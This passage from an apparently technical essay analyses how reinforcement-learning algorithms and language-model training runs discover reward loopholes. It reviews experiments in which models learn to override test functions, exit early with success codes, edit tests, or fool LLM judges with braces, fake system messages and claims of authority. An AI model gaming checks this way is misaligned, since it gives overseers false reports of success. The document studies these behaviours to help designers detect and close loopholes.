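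ES has the opposite weakness. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, stress that it maximises the average score of a whole cloud of policies around θ:

J(θ) = average of F(θ + σz) over random z

Evolution strategies average the score of an exploit that works only at a precise setting with the scores of its near misses. Suppose the robot scores 1 for closing the cover, which it can do only while one parameter is within 0.01 of the right value, and scores 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.02, which Lehman and colleagues used to train a simulated humanoid to walk, only 38% of perturbations around the exploit would still work, so the average score would be 0.38. The robot that answers the alarm from its dock would average 0.90, assuming that small perturbations don't disturb it. The exploit would have the higher average only if σ were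 below about 0.006. If three parameters each had to be that exact, the exploit's average at σ = 0.02 would drop to 0.06.

Lehman and colleagues showed this effect on artificial two-parameter landscapes. In one, the score rises along a path that steadily narrows. ES with a large σ stopped partway, while a method that followed the local slope reached the end. Another landscape has a flat gap with no reward, which the slope-following method could not cross without added momentum. ES with a large σ crossed it because some of its perturbations landed on the far side. ES would likewise have an advantage in finding a loophole that lies beyond a stretch of useless behaviour.

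A third landscape has a ring of high scores around a hole where the score is zero. ES with a large σ settled in the middle of the hole because the perturbed points around it scored well. If an exploit had this shape, testers who examined only the central policy would miss what most of its perturbed neighbours were doing.

### What happens to one lucky success

Suppose a PPO run happens to push 20 times in a row. If one update raises the probability of each push from 0.25 to 0.30, the most that the clip encourages, the full streak becomes 1.2^20, or about 38, times more likely. Its probability is still only one in 29 billion, and PPO has by then discarded the batch that contained the success. This calculation treats each step separately, but a network that learns to push in one situation may also push in similar ones, which would make the streak more likely.

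The clip can also hold back rare actions within a single decision. The objective encourages raising an action's probability from 1% to at most 1.2%, but from 50% to as much as 60%. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization (2019)* shows that this can let a common but second-best action crowd out the best one. In its experiments on simple one-step problems with random starting policies, about 30% of trials got stuck on a worse action. If the best-scoring action is an exploit that the starting policy seldom tries, PPO may settle on honest behaviour and miss the loophole.

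SAC's replay buffer gives a lucky success more chances to affect the policy. If the algorithm makes one update per step and each update samples 256 stored steps, each stored step is used 256 times on average before it is overwritten, however large the buffer is. The reward first raises Q for the last push in the streak. Later updates raise it for the nineteenth push, then the eighteenth, and so on back to the first. This works only if the network's input shows how long the robot has been pushing, since otherwise the first push and the nineteenth look the same. The buffer doesn't make the first success more likely.

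In ES, how much a single perturbation that finds an exploit affects the update depends on how the scores are weighted. With raw scores, one perturbation that scored a thousand times more than the rest would dominate the update. Salimans and colleagues replace the scores with ranks to reduce the influence of such outliers, so the exploit gets only the weight of the top rank. In a population of about 800, with ranks centred on zero, that is roughly 0.25% of the total weight. Chrabaszcz and colleagues use an older form of ES that keeps only the best 50 of 798 perturbations and gives more weight to the top scorers among them. By their formula, the best one gets about 8% of the weight.

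Testers can save the highest-scoring episode or perturbed policy from each round and inspect it, even if later updates move the policy away from that behavior.

### The price of exact actions in SAC

With four equally likely actions, the entropy at each step is ln 4, or about 1.39. A policy that always pushes has zero entropy, so over twenty steps it earns 20 × 1.39 × α, or 27.7α, less entropy bonus than acting at random. If closing the cover is worth one point and random behaviour scores nothing, the exploit beats random behaviour only when α is below about 0.036. Multiplying the draft reward by ten raises that threshold tenfold, although the same policies still score best on the draft reward.

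*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which the entropy bonus makes the worse choice score higher. The agent first chooses between two states. In the good one, a tenth of the available range of actions earns 1 and everything else loses 20. In the bad one, every action loses 1. The best policy goes to the good state and acts within that tenth. But at an entropy weight of α = 1, counting reward and entropy together, the good state is worth about −0.6 and the bad one −0.3. SAC learned to go to the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one. If α were below about 0.87, the good state would be worth more even with entropy counted.

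More training would not help, because SAC has already reached the optimum of its own objective. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated quadrotor, a four-propeller drone. SAC learned to fly it under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics, where PPO could succeed.

This penalty applies to any behaviour that requires precision, including honest behaviour. With the original, easily covered sensor, the robot can cover it in one step and then act at random for the other 49 without losing any score. The honest robot has to stay beside the boiler and inspect it when the bell rings. Both score 1.00, so the entropy bonus favours the exploit.

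The temperature setting, α, can change this outcome. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, adjust α automatically to keep the policy's average entropy above a chosen minimum. The policy can then be exact in a few situations if it is random enough in the others, so it may still be able to carry out a short, precise exploit within a long episode. In the original SAC experiments, which used a fixed temperature, small rewards left the policy almost uniformly random. A SAC run may therefore find no loophole only because the draft reward was too small to outweigh the entropy bonus, and designers should check that the run learned something before they count it.

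### Rewards that arrive late

Discounting can keep PPO and SAC from learning an exploit whose reward comes long after the actions that cause it. Suppose an exploit earns 100 points after 500 steps, while an honest action earns one point immediately. With γ = 0.99, the delayed reward is worth 100 × 0.99^500, or 0.66, when the agent chooses, so PPO and SAC would favour the honest action. ES as Salimans and colleagues use it adds up reward over the whole episode without discounting, so the exploit would score 100 and the honest action 1.

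Because ES uses only the episode's total reward, it gets no information about which action earned that reward. Salimans and colleagues argue that this matters less in long episodes. The noise in a basic policy-gradient estimate, the kind that PPO builds on, grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding term for ES does not grow. Discounting reduces the noise for PPO but undervalues late rewards.

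### Derivations and conjectures

The odds of a 20-push streak, the dilution of exact exploits in ES, the entropy penalty in SAC and the effect of discounting all follow from the update rules and the stated assumptions. The idea that they decide which loopholes a real test finds is still a conjecture, as are the suggestions that ES without virtual batch normalisation finds more repeated-action exploits and that a replay buffer noticeably raises *p*. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a bug in the game Q\*bert with ES, but we can't tell from one case which feature of the search was responsible.

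To test this directly, researchers could plant two loopholes in the same simulator, one that requires a long repeated action and one that works only within a narrow range of parameters. They could then count how many seeds of each algorithm learn each exploit in the same number of simulated steps. If these derivations carry over to trained networks, ES with a large σ should do better on the repeated-action loophole and worse on the narrow one.

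### What counts as variety

For a loophole search, two configurations differ meaningfully if one would learn some plausible exploit much more often than the other. Based on the update rules, such a difference may come from the exploration noise, the starting policy, how credit is assigned to actions, or how later rewards are discounted, all of which are hard to infer from the algorithm's name.

| Change | What it alters | Likely variety |
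|---|---|---|
| PPO to GRPO, same language model | Credit assignment | Small, since both sample answers from the same policy and use clipped updates |
| PPO to ES with a large σ | Noise, credit assignment and discounting | Large |
| PPO with a new choice every step to PPO with choices held for four steps | Noise | Large for repeated actions |
| SAC at a high temperature to SAC at a low one | Noise and the value of exact actions | Large for precise exploits |
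| PPO from a random network to PPO from a policy that often pushes | Starting policy | Large for the stiff cover |

How differently ES searches depends on σ. In *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) prove that in networks with many parameters, the ES update nearly equals a finite-difference estimate, which measures how the score changes when the parameters move slightly. If σ is also small, both approximate the slope of the score. They suspect that this explains the success of ES, which would mean it is not a new kind of search.

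This conflicts less with Lehman and colleagues than it seems to, because Raisbeck and colleagues compare ES with finite differences that use perturbations of the same size, while Lehman and colleagues compare it with finite differences that use tiny ones. The total length of an ES perturbation is about σ times the square root of the number of parameters, or about 8 for the walking humanoid's 167,000 parameters and σ = 0.02. That may or may not be small, depending on the network. Lehman and colleagues found that networks trained with ES kept significantly more of their score under such perturbations than networks trained with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. This suggests that ES did more than follow the local slope, at least at that setting.

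Distance between the trained networks is not a reliable measure of variety either. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained the same language model with ES and with GRPO. ES moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far, in a nearly perpendicular direction, but accuracy was similar and models partway between the two also performed well. They attribute most of the ES movement to random drift that had little effect on the task. It is better to compare the behaviours that each method tries. Ba and colleagues report that GRPO narrowed the range of a model's answers while ES largely preserved it.

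## Experiments that repeat training on a known loophole

The calculations so far used assumed values of *p*. Researchers can measure *p* by leaving a known loophole open, training several times and counting the runs that learn the exploit. Few have done this with more than three seeds. Researchers have much more often studied how scores vary from seed to seed, but that variation doesn't show how often runs learn an exploit.

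### What a spread in scores leaves out

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. The average learning curves for two groups of five runs looked as if they came from different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends that researchers report intervals and the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the scores before averaging. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) discusses tolerance intervals, which give the range that a chosen share of individual runs should fall in.

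Results also vary between training runs for language models. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards. With one reward, a measure of behaviour was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across the three runs, so single runs could have supported opposite conclusions. The differences between runs were larger than the difference between the two rewards.

None of these statistics gives the frequency of an exploit. Suppose that five of ten boiler-room runs wait at the dock and score 0.90, and the other five score 1.00. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.05 whether those other five wait beside the boiler, which would make the exploit's frequency zero, or cover the sensor, which would make it 50%. If all ten runs score 1.00, the standard deviation is zero, and anywhere from none to all of them could be exploits. If one run in ten finds an exploit with an unusually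 high score, the interquartile mean leaves that run out because it is in the top quarter.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives a real example of models that behave differently despite nearly equal scores. It trained language models to write code using three selections of tests, with three seeds for each. The larger model passed 61.7% of problems with the strictest selection and 61.6% with all the tests, with standard deviations of half a point or less. But the strictest selection consistently led to more programs that exceeded their resource limits.

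### One loophole, many runs

*Steering RL Training* is a benchmark in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, solves programming problems. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer, but not that an answer can define its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. Before training, the model exploited this loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers then trained it with GRPO for 200 steps of 256 answers each, so at the starting rate an attempt would occur about once every four steps.

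The benchmark included three runs of each setup, and all three without a countermeasure were exploiting the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. A run counted as exploiting once exploits outnumbered correct answers in a training step. After training, these models exploited the loophole on about 79% of test problems, compared with about 0% for models trained without the loophole. The benchmark also covered two other prompts and two other loopholes, apparently with one run each, and in all four runs the model learned to exploit the loophole within 200 steps.

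According to the write-up, looking at a single run "would often have led to incorrect conclusions" about the benchmark's countermeasures, where runs of the same setup with different seeds ended differently. The unmonitored runs gave consistent results.

They may have agreed only on whether the exploit appeared. *SimHack* studied the same loophole with ten runs for each of eight configurations, starting from Qwen3-4B, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the answers were exploits. The researchers repeatedly split each group of ten runs in half and compared the median steps. The medians differed by 24% on average, and by 45% in one configuration that left the most exploit-prone problems until last. If a test stopped at the median step, about half of its runs would not yet have reached the threshold.

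*SimHack*'s published figures don't show what share of runs exploited the loophole, because a run that never reaches the threshold is assigned its last step as its result. But in the configuration with the lowest learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, the two halves always agreed exactly. This would happen if none of those runs reached the threshold. If so, the lower learning rate was enough to keep the exploit from taking over with the same model and loophole.

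### Four models, two seeds each

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a replication by the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers tried to reproduce a result from the AI company Anthropic, in which models that learned exploits during training also misbehaved elsewhere. They compared two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, all with publicly available weights, on programming problems with the same three known exploits. One exploit ends the program with a success code before the tests can run.

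In one setting, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, such as fake news articles and blog posts. The prompts during reinforcement learning did not mention the exploits. Each model had two seeds. Olmo 7B and Olmo 32B learned to exploit on both seeds, while GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B did not on either seed.

Because of a misconfiguration, the team also used prompts that described the exploits when training models that had seen the synthetic documents, and all four models learned to use the exploits. A designer who had seen only the first four GPT-OSS runs might have concluded that these models don't exploit such rewards, but they did when the prompt was changed.

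A third setting used the prompts, which described the exploits and asked the model not to use them, without the synthetic documents. Each model was trained once at each of three strengths of the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting policy. All four models learned to exploit at most of these strengths. One Olmo 32B run learned the exploit and then lost it. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero and the model later learned the exploit again. Testers who examine only the final policy could miss such an exploit if training stopped while the model wasn't using it. Checkpoints saved during training would help them detect it.

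Golechha and colleagues did not get consistent exploitation at first. They made several changes:

- They replaced an easier set of problems with a harder one and filtered it until the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5%. An exploit has little advantage on problems that the model already solves honestly.
- In the synthetic-document setting, they increased the number of answers per problem and raised the upper clip limit. A larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit, and a higher limit lets its probability grow faster.
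- They tried several ways of describing the exploits in the prompt, and detailed English worked most consistently.
- They dropped the KL penalty from the synthetic-document runs, after the prompted runs had gone well without it.

Designers looking for loopholes could copy most of this list. The team had already adjusted the settings to produce exploits before the published runs, so those runs overstate how often a first attempt would succeed.

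### When exploits fail to appear

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, uses a test set of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own vulnerable checker. Every problem contains a disguised hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The team trained mainly Qwen 3 8B and 14B, both in single attempts and with feedback, and varied the mix of exploits and the hyperparameters. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In an example run, many apparent exploits were genuine but incorrect attempts at a solution that passed because the tests were incomplete. The write-up does not give the number of runs.

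A comparison using supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate example solutions, suggests that the difficulty lay partly in the models. After fine-tuning on 13 types of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits of 13 new types when told to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI planned to move its reinforcement learning to GPT-OSS, but its later *reward hacking indicators* uses supervised fine-tuning instead. This was partly because of software problems and partly because fine-tuning allowed more experiments and had a more predictable learning curve. The paper therefore doesn't show whether GPT-OSS would have learned the exploits through reinforcement learning.

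In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied collection of exploitable programming tasks. They used no synthetic documents and didn't tell the models about the exploits. They ordered the tasks to encourage exploration and used no KL penalty. Both models learned to exploit reliably by trial and error, though Kimi never found the exploits in one group of tasks. GPT-OSS most often overwrote the tests or read out the expected answers, while Kimi most often wrote the expected answers into its program. Yudelson and Ivanov don't say how many seeds they used, and they mention too few seeds as one possible limit on their results.

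The same model family can therefore look safe in one environment and unsafe in another. Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole in every unmonitored run of *Steering RL Training*, but larger Qwen 3 models barely exploited any in EleutherAI's experiments. A likely reason is that replacing run_tests() works on every problem in the first environment, so each success makes the model more likely to use the same trick on all of them. In EleutherAI's environment, each exploit works only against the checker it targets. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models which learn to exploit one problem tend not to start exploiting others. They wouldn't need to find new exploits if the same one worked on every problem. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two teams also used different model sizes and training settings.

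*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) kept the environment fixed and changed the model. The task is to combine given numbers into a target number, and the model can edit both the problem and the test. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit this. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 example solutions, of which 1.2% happened to contain exploits. After reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, exploited the task in over 96% of its answers. When the researchers removed the exploits from the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning, exploitation stayed near zero.

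That last comparison is good evidence that the starting policy matters, since little else changed. The count of two models in eight is harder to interpret. If each model had a single run, eight equally vulnerable models with *p* = 0.25 would produce exactly two exploiting runs 31% of the time.

### What to count

One other paper, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), reports results for five seeds of one configuration, which used GRPO with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. Before training, 56% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training on only 320 sampled answers, that share had risen in all five seeds, to an average of 98%. This exploit was about as easy to find as an exploit can be, since the starting policy already used it in most of the answers that earned a reward.

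The runs in *Steering RL Training*, where the exploit started out rare, took more than 20,000 answers to reach the same point. The number of attempts probably matters together with how often the starting policy produces an exploit. Lyu and colleagues use that frequency to predict which loophole a run will find.

Many papers report the share of answers that are exploits rather than the share of runs that exploit. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies a monitor that penalises exploits while Qwen3-8B learns to program. When the model was trained without the penalty, 82% to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were exploits, depending on the setting. An average of 85% could mean that every run exploited in 85% of its passing solutions, or that 17 of 20 runs always exploited and the other three never did. Only the second case would make *p* less than 1.

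A training run without hacking counts as evidence only if the agent learned something. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes about its own short training runs that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack".

### The frequencies side by side

This table gives exact 95% intervals with 2.5% at each end, so the upper limits for clean runs are somewhat higher than the one-sided bounds given earlier.

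| Source and setting | Starting model | Runs | Exploiting runs | 95% interval for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training*, no countermeasure | Qwen3-4B | 3 | 3 | 29–100% |
| Golechha and colleagues, synthetic documents | Olmo 7B | 2 | 2 | 16–100% |
| Golechha and colleagues, synthetic documents | Olmo 32B | 2 | 2 | 16–100% |
| Golechha and colleagues, synthetic documents | GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 0 | 0–84% |
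| Golechha and colleagues, synthetic documents | GPT-OSS 120B | 2 | 0 | 0–84% |
| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | Model that already exploits | 5 | 5 | 48–100% |
| Golechha and colleagues, prompts only | Four models | 12 | Most | No exact count |
| EleutherAI, no request to exploit | Qwen 3 8B and 14B | Not stated | Few, if any | No exact count |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Not stated | "Reliably" | No exact count |

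With two seeds, even opposite results have overlapping intervals. Two exploiting runs are compatible with any *p* above 16%, and two clean runs with any *p* below 84%. Pooling the rows would narrow the intervals, but the result would not describe any configuration that anyone could train.

### Does the seed matter less than the model?

In every configuration with an exact count, either all runs exploited the loophole or none did, across seeds. This suggests that whether a run exploits the loophole depends on the starting model and the environment, and hardly at all on the seed.

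The synthetic-document runs allow a rough test of the first half of that idea. Suppose the model made no difference and chance alone picked the four exploiting runs out of eight. In six of the 70 ways to pick four runs, both seeds agree for every model, so this would happen by luck about 9% of the time. In two of the 70, or 3%, all the Olmo runs fall on one side and all the GPT-OSS runs on the other. That split is fairly good evidence of a difference between the families, though nobody had singled out this comparison beforehand.

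The Olmo models started from checkpoints without post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model into an assistant, whereas the GPT-OSS models had already been through it. The difference between the two families' results could therefore come from either the model family or the training stage.

The evidence that the seed hardly matters is much weaker. If each Olmo run had an 80% chance of learning the exploit and each GPT-OSS run had a 20% chance, the observed pattern would have a probability of 0.8^8, or 17%, so it can't rule these values out. At *p* = 0.2, designers who tested their reward on GPT-OSS would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of finding the exploit, and two clean seeds would be very weak evidence that the model can't learn it.

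The choice of environments also makes seeds look more consistent than they may be elsewhere. Researchers who study exploits need environments that produce them. *Steering RL Training* made its problems hard enough to produce exploits within a reasonable number of steps, Golechha and colleagues adjusted their setup for the same reason, and EleutherAI stopped using the Qwen 3 models. This favours configurations with *p* close to 1, where seeds almost always agree. Two seeds disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is about 10% at *p* = 0.95 but 50% at *p* = 0.5.

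Unlike these experimenters, designers with a draft reward don't know what the loophole is and have not adjusted the training to find it. After a few repairs, they have probably removed the loopholes that most runs would find, and the remaining ones may have a low *p*. One seed could then find a loophole that another misses.

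## Predicting which loophole a run will find

Designers can partly predict which exploit a run will learn by checking how often the starting policy already produces it. The reward's flaws alone are a poor guide. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a policy on mathematics problems and used small language models to judge the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. One judge accepted answers made only of symbols, such as a lone opening brace, on 24% of test problems, yet the policy didn't exploit this flaw. Fine-tuning then made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers, but after about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned version, the policy was collecting rewards for single symbols and gibberish.

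Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues tested a different explanation, which also takes into account how often the policy produces each kind of worthless answer.

### Exposure

GRPO can reinforce a worthless answer only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two rates into a pattern's exposure:

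exposure = responses per step × production rate × acceptance rate

The production rate is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern. The acceptance rate is the share of problems on which the judge marks the pattern correct. Exposure is therefore the number of rewards that answers following the pattern receive per training step at the start of a run.

Each step in the experiments used 32 problems with eight responses each, or 256 responses. If the policy produces a pattern 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.60, or about 6 accepted responses per step. If the policy produced it only 0.3% of the time, the exposure would be about 0.5, even though the judge would accept it at the same rate.

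Lyu and colleagues measured both rates before training. They showed each pattern to each judge on 471 problems and sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of training problems. They predicted that the pattern with the highest exposure would take hold first.

### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in a short round of fine-tuning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced some with worthless ones, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. Across three seeds, each pattern had each of these shares once. Together the planted answers made up about a quarter of the examples.

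The judges were seven language models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. Lyu and colleagues used four in the core experiment and held out three to test whether the results would transfer. They also split the problems into hard ones, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times.

| Main runs | Problems | Runs | Runs with exploitation |
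|---|---|---|---|
| Four core judges | Hard | 12 | 7 |
| Four core judges | Easy | 12 | 0 |
| Three held-back judges | Hard | 9 | 5 |
| Control, nothing planted | Hard | 3 | 0 |

Each run lasted 300 steps, and the policy gave 200 test answers every ten steps. A pattern counted as having taken hold when its share of wrong but accepted answers was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests.

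### Which pattern took hold first

In all 12 runs with exploitation, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the rate at which the policy produced a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest production rate in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither rate.

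Acceptance alone separates patterns that took hold from patterns that didn't almost as well as exposure does. If one of each is picked at random from the core runs, exposure ranks the one that took hold higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for acceptance and 85% for production. Ranking by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers puts it higher only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

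The lowest exposure among patterns that took hold in the main runs was 1.92, so a cut-off set at that value fits those runs by construction. The held-back judges were a fairer test. In runs with those judges, the cut-off correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine cases. The ninth run had an exposure of 2.74 but showed no exploitation.

Exposure also predicted the timing. The first patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before they took hold, and a pattern with twice the exposure took hold in about half as many steps. Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve is close to

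onset step ≈ 280 / exposure

An exposure of 6 gives an onset at about step 47, and an exposure of 0.5 gives one at about step 560, well after these runs ended. The cut-off of 1.92 may therefore be partly due to the length of the runs.

The two judges that puzzled Huang and colleagues fit this account. The fine-tuned judge accepts a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and the words "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%. Their exposures in the table are estimates based on the assumption, which was roughly true, that the policy produces each pattern as often as it appeared in the fine-tuning data.

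| Seed | Share planted: brace, "Thought process:" | Exposures, fine-tuned judge | Exposures, original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0%, 1.2% | 6.5, 1.9 | 1.3, 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.3%, 4.0% | 0.5, 6.2 | 0.1, 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.2%, 0.3% | 1.9, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3 |

On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three seeds. It exploited the original judge only with seed 1, the only seed where that judge's highest exposure exceeded 1.92.

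### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before starting them. Four of these were the repeated runs in which they patched the reward to reject one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of those four runs, and acceptance alone did so in none.

For the other six runs, they planted only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher production rate and the other had the higher acceptance rate. The table includes two runs for each pair, and its ranges cover both.

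| Pair | Planted pattern | Production | Acceptance | Exposure | Took hold first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Steps 60 and 50 |
| 1 | Bare assertion of correctness | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | |
| 2 | Lone brace | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Step 40 in both |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | |
| 3 | Bare assertion of correctness | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Steps 60 and 50 |
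| 3 | Fake system message | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure came first, within the predicted range of steps but before the middle of that range. These runs are the best evidence for the theory because each had its own starting policy and recorded prediction. They don't show how often exploitation occurs, because Lyu and colleagues trained only starting policies whose highest exposure was at least 2.5.

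### Why hard problems favour exploits

In seven pairs of core runs that differed only in problem difficulty, exploitation occurred on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. No pair showed the reverse. Some patterns on easy problems didn't take hold even with exposures as high as 9.4.

This happens because GRPO scores each answer against the others to the same problem. A rewarded answer therefore affects training more when fewer of the others are rewarded. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and almost two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much effect on hard problems as on easy ones.

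Whether training reinforces an exploit pattern also depends on how often the judge rejects it compared with the average answer. Suppose a judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time. Training reinforces the pattern on hard problems, where the average answer succeeds only about 21% of the time, but discourages it on easy problems, where the average is about 64%. A score that adds this comparison to exposure separated the successful patterns from the others 99% of the time in the core runs.

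The easy and hard problems also differed in their mix of two sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. But Golechha and colleagues, too, had to switch to harder problems to get consistent exploitation.

Harder problems may also make policies produce exploits more often. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five finished models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding puzzle at five levels of difficulty. For most combinations of model and game, exploitation rose with difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared standard and hard versions of its tasks, and all 13 models exploited the hard versions at least as often as the standard ones. Neither experiment trained the models further, so the results are evidence about how often policies produce exploits, not about how training reinforces them.

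Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found that very easy tasks can also encourage exploitation. The company trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts that followed certain rules, and secretly rewarded it for including the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the stated task was almost impossible, after 47 when the model already did it perfectly, and after 58 or 77 when the model could steadily improve at it.

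The difference probably comes from how the rewards combine. A text that follows all the rules can still gain by including "silver", so a model that has mastered the task can raise its score only through the hidden reward. In the mathematics experiments, a worthless answer replaces the solution and can't earn more than a correct one. Covering the alarm sensor in the boiler room is more like the mathematics case, because it replaces inspection and earns at most the same score. Designers who don't know which kind of loophole they have would do well to include hard tasks, and perhaps some that the policy has already mastered.

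### How a second exploit takes over

Exposure describes the start of a run, so it predicts the first exploit but not necessarily the last. In the two runs with the brace and "Thought process:", the judge accepted about a fifth of the starting policy's answers, compared with 69% for the brace and 86% for "Thought process:". The brace took hold first because the policy produced it more often. Once most answers were braces, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, so another brace earned almost no advantage. "Thought process:" still earned one, and it replaced the brace in both runs.

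A takeover also requires the policy to keep producing the second pattern. In one of the two runs with the claim of authority, the bare assertion of correctness took over. In the other, the policy had stopped producing the bare assertion, so the claim of authority remained. The third pair had no takeover; there, the first exploit already had the higher acceptance rate.

In all six runs where a second exploit appeared, including main and patched runs, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one. In the runs with two planted patterns, the later ones had started with exposures between 0.9 and 1.5. A pattern with an exposure below 1.92 therefore may not stay harmless once another exploit has taken hold.

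### What the seeds show about chance

The policy exploited the original judge with one seed out of three. In the main runs, each seed also had its own planted doses and starting policy, and only seed 1 often produced "Thought process:". The result could mean that *p* is about a third, but *p* could also be close to 1 for the policy from seed 1 and close to 0 for the other two.

The runs with two planted patterns are better evidence about the role of chance, because the two runs in each pair had the same planted shares. Their seeds changed which examples Lyu and colleagues kept, the order of the examples and the sampling during training. In each pair, the same pattern took hold first in both runs, at most ten steps apart. Later changes varied more, as "Thought process:" took over from the brace much sooner in one run than in the other, and the bare assertion took over in only one of its two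 runs.

This agrees with the earlier experiments in which all seeds of a configuration gave the same result. If a pattern's exposure is high enough to take hold early in a run, nearly every seed should find it. Results are more likely to differ between seeds when the predicted onset is near the end of the run. With the original judge and seed 0, the brace's exposure of about 1.3 gives a predicted onset at about step 215, but the 90% range is about step 115 to step 400. Some repeats of that run with other random numbers might well produce the exploit within 300 steps.

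### When more seeds add little

If exposure is very low, extra seeds are unlikely to help. The original policy produced a known pattern in 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if the judge accepted all of them, the combined exposure would be only 256 × 19 / 174,760, or about 0.03. A 300-step run would contain about eight such responses, while the first exploits in the main runs needed 234 or more rewards. Only about one run in 2,400 would contain 20 or more such responses by chance.

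A hundred clean runs from this policy would support an upper bound of 3% on *p*. The bound would be correct, but it would mostly reflect how seldom the policy tries these answers. The three clean control runs are a small example of this.

To increase exposure, it makes more sense to raise the rate at which the policy produces a pattern. Planting a pattern at 4% gave it several hundred times the exposure that all 14 patterns together had in the original policy's answers. Designers can get a similar effect from a different starting model or from a prompt that mentions possible exploits, as the GPT-OSS runs by Golechha and colleagues showed. Sampling the starting policy before training gives an early indication of whether such a change is needed.

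### Exploits left in fine-tuning data

Planting patterns in a quarter of the examples is artificial, but ordinary fine-tuning data can contain exploits by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues used example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept every solution that passed the tests, a common way of filtering such data, and so let through the 1.2% that had passed by changing the tests or the problem.

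That was enough to bring exploitation back during reinforcement learning in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If a policy reproduced the exploits at the rate in its examples, it would earn about three rewards from them per training step, assuming 256 responses per step. That is above the cut-off of 1.92, although Lyu and colleagues used a different model, task and learning rate.

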